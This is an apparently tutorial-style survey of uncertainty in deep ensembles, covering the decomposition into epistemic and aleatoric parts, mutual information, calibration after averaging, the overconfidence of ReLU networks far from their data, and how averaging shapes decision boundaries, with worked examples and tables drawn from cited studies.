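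Predicting what the thermometer will show tomorrow requires the total variance, while estimating the average temperature on such days requires only the epistemic part. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, argue that a deep ensemble makes the epistemic part too small. Many weight settings near each trained member fit the data almost as well, but the formula includes only the one that training reached. To correct this, they keep the trained networks, fit a Gaussian to the last-layer weights around each member, and add the resulting variance to the epistemic part. The mean stays the same. If noise dominates, the correction makes little difference to the total variance.

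### Which score suits which decision

In selective prediction, a classifier can pass its least certain cases to a person. It should pass on the cases it is most likely to get wrong, whatever the reason, so total uncertainty is the right score. A classifier that ranks cases by mutual information would keep every input for which all members predict a probability of 0.5, although it gets half of them wrong. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove that the best order is by expected loss. For an ensemble, this is total uncertainty measured with the same loss used to evaluate the predictions the classifier keeps. The score is one minus the largest averaged probability if the loss counts errors, and predictive entropy if the loss is the NLL.

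These scores rank inputs identically when there are two classes, but can rank them differently when there are more. For example, an averaged prediction of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 has an entropy of 1 bit and a 50% chance of error. An averaged prediction of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 has a higher entropy, 1.7 bits, but a lower chance of error, 45%.

Active learning is the opposite case. Here a model chooses which unlabeled examples a person should label next, and total uncertainty would waste labels on inputs that are inherently a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty is the better guide, but it comes in several forms. Hofman and colleagues define it as the extra loss from predicting the ensemble's average when some member's probabilities are the true ones, averaged over the members. With the NLL as the loss, this is mutual information. With the Brier score, it is the members' average squared distance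 from the ensemble's prediction. With the error count (zero-one loss), it is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(\max_k p_k^{(m)} - p_{\hat k}^{(m)}\Big)$$

where $\hat k$ is the class the ensemble predicts. This version is zero whenever all members favour the same class. If five members give blue 0.99, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the mutual information is 0.10 bits, but a label would be unlikely to change the predicted class. In Hofman and colleagues' experiments, choosing examples by the zero-one version needed the fewest labels on MNIST and two sets of medical images. They used small networks with Monte Carlo dropout, so the result is a good reason to try this score with a deep ensemble but no guarantee that it will win.

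Of the three epistemic scores, mutual information was the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 test images from CIFAR-100 test images with an AUROC of 0.860 using mutual information, 0.852 using the Brier version and 0.762 using the zero-one version. The order was the same with two other sets of unfamiliar images. The comparison did not include predictive entropy, so it doesn't show whether mutual information beats it. Mutual information can miss an unfamiliar image when every member gives all classes nearly equal probabilities, because it is then close to zero while predictive entropy is high.

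Sometimes the cost of an error depends heavily on the class. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split mutual information into a contribution from each class:

$$C_k = \frac{\text{variance of } p_k \text{ across members}}{2\,\bar p_k}$$

The contributions, in nats, add up to approximately the mutual information. In the third row of the table, where the members disagree mildly, the sum is 0.069 bits and the mutual information is 0.071 bits. In the second row, where the members predict opposite classes, the sum is 0.69 bits and the mutual information is 0.89 bits. Dividing by $\bar p_k$ keeps the contributions of rare classes from being negligible, since the variance of a probability near zero is always small.

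A test of this method used 39,970 photographs of the retina, where the dangerous error is to classify a serious case of diabetic eye disease as safe. Deferring cases according to how much the serious classes contributed to the uncertainty reduced that error by 34.7% compared with using mutual information, averaged across different numbers of cases kept by the model. The predictions came from 30 samples of a Bayesian network, but the formula applies equally to the members of a deep ensemble.

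### The Bayesian reading

Calling disagreement "epistemic uncertainty" assumes that the members represent what the data leave open. In Bayesian statistics, that is the job of the posterior, the probability distribution over weights w after seeing the data D. The ideal prediction averages over all of it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that deep ensembles approximate this integral, often better than methods labelled Bayesian. Hoffmann and Elster state the assumptions for regression. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights, so each trained member is a local peak of the posterior. The ensemble replaces the posterior with M point masses of equal probability, one at each member's peak.

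A deep ensemble approximates the posterior crudely, but Wilson and Izmailov argue that the quality of the prediction matters more. If two weight settings compute nearly the same function, adding the second to the average barely changes the prediction. A typical variational method describes a single basin, in which the functions are similar, while separately trained ensemble members usually land in different basins. A few members from different basins can therefore approximate the integral over the posterior better than many samples from one basin.

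They tested this on a one-dimensional regression problem small enough to solve almost exactly with 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to that solution, and its error fell quickly as they added members. The variational method was far too confident between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it did not help. A toy problem cannot establish how good the approximation is for large image networks.

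Their argument is also stronger for the averaged prediction than for the disagreement score. A few well-chosen points may give an accurate average without having the right spread, which mutual information depends on.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, examined the spread in a case that mathematics can describe exactly. As the layers of a network become infinitely wide, training on squared error from a random initial function $f_0$ leads to the function

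$$f_\infty(x) = \underbrace{\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}Y}_{\text{same for every member}} + \underbrace{f_0(x) - \Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}f_0(X)}_{\text{differs between members}}$$

X and Y are the training inputs and targets. The neural tangent kernel Θ describes how strongly a training step on one input changes the output at another. At a training input the second part is zero, so all members agree there. At other inputs, it is the part of the member's initial function that training does not remove. This is the same kind of leftover noise from the initial weights that Young describes.

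These functions would be samples from a posterior only if the covariance of the initial functions were proportional to Θ. But that covariance matches only the last layer's contribution to Θ, and the earlier layers contribute as well. An infinitely wide deep ensemble is therefore not a set of posterior samples under any prior of this kind, even with unlimited members.

Bobby He and colleagues add a fixed random function to each ensemble member before training. This supplies the variance that ordinary ensembles lack, so the members become true posterior samples in the infinite-width limit. The researchers prove that the modified ensemble's predictions are at least as spread out as the ordinary ensemble's. The ordinary ensemble's predictions are in turn at least as spread out as those of a different true posterior, which results from training only the last layer.

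In practice, the repair lowered the error among predictions with at least 60% confidence by over 15% for small fully connected networks trained on MNIST and tested on a mixture of digits and unfamiliar letters, but it caused about 0.2% more errors on the digits. It made no clear difference for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a mixture with SVHN. The theory assumes squared error and networks so wide that training barely moves their weights, conditions that most classifiers don't meet.

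The result from He et al. means we can't assume that an ensemble's mutual information measures the Bayesian quantity of the same name, though it may still rank inputs well. This is consistent with Wilson and Izmailov, who say that accurate prediction does not require posterior samples.

### The frequentist reading

A frequentist analysis asks how much the prediction would change if someone collected the data and trained the network again. Jain and Bates connect this question to mutual information. They show that with n training examples, for large n, the Bayesian mutual information is approximately

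$$I \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k}$$

in nats, where $p_k$ is the true probability of class k and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the variance of its estimate. The formula has the same shape as Toure and Stephens' class contributions. It implies that doubling the data roughly halves the epistemic uncertainty. It also shows that the same variation counts for more when the true outcome is nearly certain. With two classes, an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives 0.0008 nats if the true probability is 0.5, and 0.0042 if it is 0.95.

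Since the formula contains only the variance and the true probabilities, resampling can estimate its value. Jain and Bates give every training example a random weight, train a network on the weighted data, repeat this many times, and compute mutual information from the resulting predictions. Unlike the bootstrap samples used in bagging, random weighting doesn't leave any examples out. Jain and Bates prove that this estimate approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows.

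The estimate has two parts, one from reweighting the data and one from the random seed. A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed, so it can capture only the seed part. The comparison uses one ensemble trained on each of several reweighted datasets and another trained on the original data. The table gives the data part and an ordinary deep ensemble's mutual information, both relative to the seed part. The last column shows how closely the ensemble and the seed part agree in ranking the test inputs, where 1 is perfect agreement.

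| Task | Training examples | Data part | Deep ensemble | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

On every task, the part of the uncertainty that comes from the random seed is larger than the part that comes from the training data, and the deep ensemble tracks the seed part closely. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble's value is about 78% of the full estimate (0.94 out of 1.21), but it is only about 54% on the small skin-lesion dataset, where a user would most want the missing data part. The true data part is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because seed noise that has not averaged out is counted as an effect of the data. By a rough calculation, this adds about 0.1 to the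 data part with ten seeds per dataset, and about 0.25 with the four used for ImageNet.

The experiments are more convincing than the link to the theorem. The proof assumes that the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities. Otherwise, all members can share an error that does not show up in their disagreement. The proof also assumes that only one setting gives the true probabilities. With enough data, training to the best fit would then give the same answer from every seed, and the seed part would disappear. In the experiments the seed part is the larger one, so these networks do not meet the conditions of the proof. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

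They also suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. This is true of the averaged prediction, whose variance due to random seeds is a fifth of a single network's with five members and a fiftieth with fifty. But the reported mutual information does not fall, because it measures how much individual members differ. As the ensemble grows, more of the remaining variation in its average comes from the data, and a deep ensemble does not measure that part. Under the Bayesian interpretation, the members' disagreement is still informative in a very large ensemble, because each member is a function that the data have not ruled out.

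### Objections to mutual information

Wimmer and colleagues question whether mutual information is the right measure of epistemic uncertainty, even with perfect posterior samples. One property they say such a measure should have is that it is highest when the learner knows nothing. Suppose a learner considers every probability of blue between 0 and 1 equally plausible, the usual way to represent complete ignorance. Predictive entropy is 1 bit, but mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the remaining 0.72 bits count as aleatoric uncertainty. A learner who knows that the probability is either 0 or 1, and considers both equally plausible, knows more but has a higher mutual information of 1 bit.

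The same thing happens in a five-member ensemble. Members that predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are spread evenly across the probability range, but their mutual information is only 0.26 bits, compared with 0.89 for the members at 0.99 and 0.01. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance.

Another objection is that mutual information depends on where the predictions lie as well as how far apart they are. If the probability of blue is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, mutual information is 0.04 bits. For the equally wide range from 0.6 to 1, it is 0.07 bits. Toure and Stephens defend this dependence because a score without it would ignore disagreement about rare classes. Jain and Bates's expansion supports them. If the true outcome is nearly certain, variation in the estimates mostly reflects ignorance that more data could remove.

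A third criticism does not hold up. Wimmer and colleagues say that mutual information can fail to rise when the predictions spread out around an unchanged average. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, who all co-wrote that critique, later showed that it never falls in this situation. The example in Wimmer and colleagues' paper compares two cases with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5, so it does not test what happens when the average stays the same.

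The most serious practical problem is that the aleatoric part, average member entropy, is an estimate from networks that may have learned little. Wimmer and colleagues trained ten-member ensembles on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured the three quantities on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Share of training data | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
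| 1% | 0.943 | 0.710 | 0.232 |
| 2% | 0.775 | 0.443 | 0.332 |
| 10% | 0.307 | 0.155 | 0.152 |
| 100% | 0.119 | 0.048 | 0.071 |

The photographs and their labels were equally noisy throughout, so the aleatoric part should have stayed the same, but it fell by more than nine-tenths. With 1% of the data, most of the uncertainty came from having too few examples, but three-quarters of it appeared as aleatoric because each member's own prediction was uncertain. Someone relying on the split would have concluded that more data could not help much. Mutual information even rose when the training data doubled from 1% to 2%.

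Wimmer and colleagues doubt that any measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can add up to total uncertainty while a model is still learning. At the start, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they are on the same scale, the aleatoric part, which is their difference, is zero even when the data are noisy. The researchers suggest treating this difference as, at best, a lower bound on the noise.

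Later replacements each address part of the problem. Hofman and colleagues' family of measures lets the user choose the loss, but every version still computes the aleatoric part from the members' own predictions. Toure and Stephens's sum also fails to reach its maximum for complete ignorance. Credal methods make a larger change by replacing the single distribution with a set of candidate distributions. For most users, it is sensible to keep predictive entropy for total uncertainty, treat mutual information as a measure of disagreement, and avoid reading average member entropy as label noise when the members are inaccurate or poorly calibrated.

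### Calibrate after averaging

Averaging makes predictions less confident. This helps when the members are overconfident, and it helps explain why early deep ensembles were well calibrated. If the members are already calibrated, averaging makes the ensemble underconfident.

Suppose member A predicts a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 for blue, equally often and always correctly. Member B cannot distinguish the classes and always predicts 0.5. Both members are calibrated, but their average is 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9, and 0.3 when it is 0.1. The ensemble is therefore underconfident, with 70% confidence and 90% accuracy.

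Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove this for two classes in general. They subtract the Brier score that a model's own probabilities imply from the score it actually gets. The result is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an ensemble of equally weighted members, it is

$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\text{DC}\big(p^{(i)}\big) - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p^{(i)}-p^{(j)}\big)^2\Big]$$

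The last term is the members' disagreement, so the diversity that makes an ensemble accurate also makes it less confident. In the example, both members have a DC of 0, but the ensemble has a DC of −0.08.

The usual remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Predictions become less confident when the temperature τ is above 1 and more confident when it is below 1. The value used is the one that minimises the NLL on validation data. Scaling the final prediction doesn't affect accuracy, because the order of the classes stays the same. A temperature of 0.39 would turn the 0.7 in the example back into 0.9.

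Rahaman and Thiery compared scaling before and after averaging on the full CIFAR-100 training set:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

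Calibrating each network first produced the worst-calibrated predictor in the table. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) also concludes, from theory and its own experiments on CIFAR-100, that the ensemble's prediction needs calibrating even if every member is calibrated.

Modern training methods such as mixup can make the problem worse. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, and often leaves it underconfident. With mixup and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, calibration error rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen, even though the Brier score improved. Scaling after averaging reduced the error to about 3% at every ensemble size, and needed only 50 validation images because it fits a single number. Replacing the average with a median, or leaving out extreme predictions, did not consistently help.

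Scaling only the averaged prediction makes the entropy formula invalid, because the members' entropies are still computed from the unscaled probabilities. If all five members predict 0.6, a temperature of 0.5 raises the ensemble's prediction to 0.69. Its entropy is then 0.89 bits and the average member entropy is 0.97, so the formula gives a mutual information of −0.08, which is impossible because mutual information cannot be negative. One solution is to compute mutual information from the original probabilities and use the scaled average only for the prediction. Another is to apply one temperature to every member, chosen to minimize the NLL of the averaged prediction. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, this was about as accurate and well calibrated as scaling after averaging, and it keeps the three entropies consistent.

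## What averaging does to a decision boundary

How the scores from the last section vary across inputs depends on where each member's decision boundary lies and how quickly its confidence rises on either side. The training examples largely determine both near the data, but the architecture matters most far from it, where the behaviour of ReLU networks is simple enough to work out by hand.

### A single ReLU network far from its data

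Each hidden unit of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. A unit is therefore either off, with output zero, or on, in which case it passes on its sum unchanged. While no unit switches between on and off, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so all its layers together amount to one formula for the scores:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

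Each class has a row of slopes in the matrix V and a constant in the vector a. A function of this form is affine, which means its graph is flat. Inputs with the same pattern of on and off units form a region with flat sides, and a finite network has finitely many patterns. The whole network is therefore piecewise affine, with flat pieces joined along creases.

Take a network with one input and two hidden units, in which blue's score exceeds red's by

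$$g(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 3\max(0, x - 1)$$

Between x = 0 and x = 1, the gap rises from 0 to 2. Beyond x = 1, both units are on and the gap is 3 − x, so the predicted class changes from blue to red at x = 3. There is no crease after x = 1, so the gap keeps falling as x grows. At x = 10 it is −7, and the predicted probability of red is 0.999, even if all the training examples lie between 0 and 4.

The same thing happens with more inputs. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a ray from the origin cannot re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one. In that last region, the score of class k at the point αx is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where x is the direction of the ray and $v_k$ is the class's row of V. As α increases, the gap between the class with the largest $\langle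 v_k, x\rangle$ and every other class grows linearly, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1.

This is the proof behind the result of Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks are usually overconfident far from their data. Their theorem has one condition, which is that no region's matrix V contains two identical rows. Then for almost every input x there is a class k with

$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \text{ grows}$$

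"Almost every" leaves out the directions in which two classes tie for the fastest-growing score. Those directions run parallel to a decision boundary, and the probability of picking one at random is zero.

If two rows are identical, the gap between those two classes stays constant throughout the region. The small network above has such a region to the left of zero, where both units are off and the probability is 0.5 at any distance. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway, but small networks on toy data may be less regular. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) looked for a related irregularity, a zero entry in V, in a small classifier on synthetic data and found one at 6.3% of the plotted points, all in the same outer region.

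The theorem does not give the distance at which confidence becomes extreme, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They generated images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the range possible for a real image. But when the researchers forced the values back into that range, over 98% of the images still received more than 95% confidence.

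Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because it divides the gap by a constant and the gap keeps growing. Training can only delay extreme confidence. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise images, including noise altered to raise the confidence. On CIFAR-10, the median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3, and the share of overconfident predictions within the permitted range fell from 99.9% to 3.4%.

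A radial basis function (RBF) network behaves in the opposite way. Each of its scores is a weighted sum of bumps, with one bump centred on each training example $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

All the bumps fade with distance, so every score is close to zero far from the data, and every class gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also derived a distance that is sufficient for this. With two classes, γ = 1, and class weights that differ by 100 in total, both probabilities are between 0.49 and 0.51 for any input at least about 2.9 units from the nearest example. If the weights differ by 10,000, the distance rises only to about 3.6.

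An RBF network thus has the property many people expect of a deep ensemble. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) points out that a ReLU classifier's architecture must be changed to give it this property. A Gaussian distribution over the weights is not enough, since with two classes it only lowers the limit of the confidence from 1 to a smaller constant, according to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020).

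### From confidence to votes

The theorem applies to each member of an ensemble separately, and each member has its own regions and its own last region along a given ray. If every member meets the condition, then in almost every direction each one's probability for some class tends to 1, so far from the data each member's prediction is effectively a vote for one class.

Let $v_k$ now stand for the final vote share of class k. As α grows,

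$$\bar p_k(\alpha x) \to v_k, \qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big) \to 0, \qquad I \to H(v)$$

The members' own entropies vanish because each member is certain, so predictive entropy and mutual information approach the same value, the entropy of the votes. With five members and two classes, only three outcomes are possible:

| Votes | Averaged probability of the leading class | Predictive entropy and mutual information |
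|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 bits |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.97 bits |

With ten classes there are seven possible values, from 0 bits when all members agree to 2.32 bits when they choose five different classes.

These limits depend on the input's direction, not its distance. Once all members are nearly certain, inputs 100 and 1,000 units away in the same direction get the same score. Aleatoric uncertainty also falls to zero, however noisy the training labels were, so if four of five members predict blue for a far-off input, its 0.72 bits of uncertainty are all epistemic.

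Ulmer and Cinà proved a closely related result for the case where a single feature grows while the others stay fixed, as when a patient has an extreme value for one blood test. Under a condition similar to that of Hein and colleagues, predictive entropy, mutual information and the variance among members all converge to fixed values. They left open how those values depend on the members' diversity. When each member ends up certain of one class, the share of members choosing each class determines the values.

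Photographs are different because their pixel values are bounded, and inputs can become unfamiliar without becoming large. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied eight datasets of images and text, with shifts such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended towards a constant, the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training set. Unfamiliar images produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed constants determine more of its output. There were exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

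This drift would have the opposite effect on an ensemble. If all members' predictions drift towards the same class frequencies, mutual information falls towards zero, whereas in the vote limit it accounts for all of the uncertainty. The vote limit is thus a worse guide for photographs than for laboratory values and sensor readings, which can be far larger than anything in the training set.

### Five straight boundaries

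Suppose the blue examples lie just above a point in the plane and the red ones just below it. Each of five ensemble members has a straight boundary through that point, at −10°, −5°, 0°, 5° and 10° to the horizontal. Fully trained linear classifiers would normally all converge to the same line, so the example illustrates the geometry of averaging, not a realistic training run.

The members disagree only in the two wedges between the outermost lines, one to the left of the point and one to the right. At a horizontal distance d from the point, each wedge is $2d \tan 10°$ high, so the band of disagreement grows in proportion to distance, as we would want. It is 0.35 high at a distance of 1 and 3.5 high at a distance of 10.

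However, each wedge spans only 20°. Together they cover 40° of 360°, so the members agree in 89% of directions. Half of the remaining directions have a vote of 4 to 1 and the other half a vote of 3 to 2. An input 10 units directly above the point is far from every training example, yet all five members predict blue with complete certainty, so its mutual information is zero.

Inside a wedge, the scores approach the vote limit gradually. Suppose each member's score gap is five times the input's distance from that member's boundary, and consider inputs in the direction 7.5° above the horizontal, where four members eventually predict blue. Entropies are in bits.

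| Distance | Members' probabilities for blue | Average | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82, 0.75, 0.66, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |

Mutual information rises with distance from the point but predictive entropy falls, so a map of predictive entropy would show this direction becoming safer, while a map of mutual information would show it becoming less safe. Close to the point, each member's prediction is uncertain because the input is near that member's own boundary. Farther out, the members make confident predictions that contradict each other. Neither score changes noticeably beyond a distance of 100.

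The ensemble still has its own decision boundary. In this example it is the horizontal line, where the outer members' probabilities balance and the average is exactly one half. Averaging replaces the sharp step across that line with several smaller steps. Far from the point, the averaged probability of blue rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 as the direction turns from −10° to 10°.

Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, a 2023 interactive demonstration co-written by Lakshminarayanan, illustrates this with red and blue points. It describes the members' disagreement as a widening of the decision boundary, especially far from the training data. In the demonstration, the effect is stronger when the members' boundaries are piecewise linear instead of straight, because they have more freedom to diverge. Moving one blue point can also produce very different maps for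 the two kinds of member.

The band in the five-line example widens with distance, but this can give too favourable an impression because the band doesn't take up a larger share of the directions. If the five boundaries were parallel and spread over 0.4 units, the band would stay 0.4 wide at every distance, and its share of directions would shrink to nothing. Far from the data, that share depends on the angles between the boundaries, because a fixed offset becomes negligible. The same rule applies to boundaries made of finitely many straight pieces, which divide the plane far from the data into a finite number of sectors, each with a fixed vote.

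### How much more members help

In some of the directions where all members agree, another member might have disagreed. Suppose that at an input far from the training data, each newly trained member has probability 0.1 of disagreeing with the majority. The probability that all M members agree with the majority is then $0.9^M$, which is 0.59 for five members, 0.35 for ten and 0.12 for twenty. A five-member ensemble would show no uncertainty at more than half of such inputs.

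If each member has a 10% chance of dissenting on an input, an ensemble needs 29 members to have at least a 95% chance of one or more dissenting votes. If the chance is 1%, it needs 299. A single dissenting vote also produces a lower mutual information score in a larger ensemble, 0.29 bits among twenty members compared with 0.72 among five. On average, an input with a 10% chance of dissent scores 0.32 bits with five members and 0.43 with twenty, approaching 0.47 as the ensemble grows. A larger ensemble mainly makes the score steadier, replacing a mixture of zeros and high values with moderate values across such inputs.

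Adding members to an ensemble does not help on inputs that every new member would classify the same way. In the five-line example, suppose the angles of new boundaries follow a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation as the original five, 7.9°. The two outermost boundaries would on average be 18° apart with five members, 30° with twenty and 40° with a hundred. The share of directions in which all members agree would fall only from 90% with five members to 84% with twenty and 78% with a hundred. An input directly above the data is more than 11 standard deviations from the typical boundary, so no ensemble of practical size would include a member that classifies it as red.

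The ensemble members all agree in those directions because of how the architecture extends its decision boundary, and training another copy from a new random start does not change that.

### Averaging is not majority voting

Far from the data, averaging the members' probabilities comes to the same thing as counting their votes. Closer in, the two can give different predictions, as Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, make clear by defining them separately:

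$$\text{averaging: } \arg\max_k \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \qquad\quad \text{voting: } \arg\max_k \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{member } m \text{ predicts } k\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose five members give blue probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.99 and 0.99. Three of the five predict red, so a majority vote gives red. A deep ensemble predicts blue because the average probability of blue is 0.67. The average is above 0.5 because the two high probabilities are much further from 0.5 than the three low ones.

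One confident member can shift the average only so far, because its probability cannot exceed 1. A member at 0.99 outweighs four members at 0.45, where the average is 0.56, but not four at 0.35, where the average is 0.48.

Averaging therefore also moves the boundary. Take two members with a single input, whose score gaps grow with slopes $s_1$ and $s_2$ from boundaries at $b_1$ and $b_2$. Their average is one half where the two gaps are equal and opposite, which is at

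$$x = \frac{s_1 b_1 + s_2 b_2}{s_1 + s_2}$$

If a member with slope 9 has its boundary at 0 and a member with slope 1 has its boundary at 1, the ensemble's boundary is at 0.1. The steeper, more confident member largely determines the ensemble's boundary. This helps if that member's confidence reflects better evidence, but hurts if the member is merely overconfident.

The five independently trained networks of Lion and colleagues evidently shared most of their errors, so their decision boundaries must run close together near the data. Each network misclassified about 7.0% of CIFAR-10 test images, and the ensemble, which averaged their probabilities, misclassified 5.6%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been wrong on about 0.3%. People often explain the accuracy of ensembles by saying that independent errors cancel. Hauptvogel and Igel prove that if members err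 independently, and each is wrong less than half the time, the error of a majority vote shrinks towards zero as members are added, but they call this setting idealised and unrealistic.

### How closely the boundaries of trained networks match

Two networks with the same test accuracy can have different decision boundaries. They then disagree on the inputs between those boundaries, which *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) calls churn. The size of that region determines how much an ensemble can gain from averaging.

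Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, measured how often two image classifiers predict the same class. They picked three CIFAR-10 training images at random and took the plane through all three, where most points are blends of the images. They then recorded each network's predicted class at 2,500 points on the plane, and repeated this for 500 sets of three images. The table gives the agreement between networks of the same architecture trained from different random starts with a standard optimiser.

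| Architecture | Agreement on the planes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Two ResNets that are each 95.3% accurate can disagree on at most 9.4% of test images, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they differ. On the planes between images, they disagreed at 16.3% of points. So the two networks agree less often between images than on the test images, though their decision boundaries are still very similar.

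These figures also limit how often the members of a five-member ensemble can disagree. In the smallest split, 4 to 1, four of the ten pairs disagree. If pairs disagree at 16.3% of points on average, a split can occur at no more than 16.3/0.4, or about 41%, of points. Five ResNets would therefore be unanimous on between 59% and 84% of the area of these planes.

Agreement between networks depends on their width, optimiser and architecture as well as their random initialisation. Somepalli and colleagues found that wider convolutional networks agree more, and that an optimiser designed to find flatter solutions raised the agreement between ResNets from 83.7% to 87.2% while slightly improving accuracy. Changes that make each member more reliable can therefore reduce the disagreement within an ensemble. Different families of architecture produced clearly different decision regions, but a deep ensemble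 uses only one architecture and so lacks that source of variety.

The runs disagreed in one situation, when the researchers gave a fifth of the training images wrong labels and trained a ResNet at about one-sixth of the standard width, just large enough to fit most of the labels. Its regions broke up into many small fragments that differed from run to run. Much narrower and much wider networks had smooth regions that were similar in every run. High disagreement among members can therefore come from the network's size as well as from a lack of data.

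On planes through images with shuffled or random pixels, by contrast, the decision regions were large and simple, and a given network assigned nearly all such images to one or two classes. One architecture, DenseNet, classified every random-pixel image as a bird. Somepalli and colleagues prove that any network whose output changes smoothly enough must give nearly the same output for almost all random-pixel images. An ensemble's uncertainty is then nearly the same for almost all such images and depends on which class each member happens to assign them, so testing it on 10,000 noise images provides little more information than testing it on a few.

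More recent work has compared the shape of the boundaries instead of their position. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes in the region belonging to a class. They found no sign of any in six ImageNet classifiers, and two CIFAR-100 networks trained from different seeds gave similar results. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how sharply boundaries curve near CIFAR-10 test images. The curvature was consistent across random seeds and the architectures they compared. Training on images altered to fool the network changed the curvature much more, making the boundaries flatter, and also moved them farther from the test images. The similar curvature across seeds suggests that a new seed produces another boundary of the same kind,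 though not necessarily in the same place.

In a scatter plot, a point deep inside its own cloud is far from the boundary in every direction. By contrast, Paiton and colleagues found that a normally trained image classifier had about 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which a change too small to notice was enough to cross the boundary. An ordinary photograph can therefore lie close to the boundary even when every ensemble member classifies it with high confidence.

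## Reading uncertainty maps on two moons and other toy data

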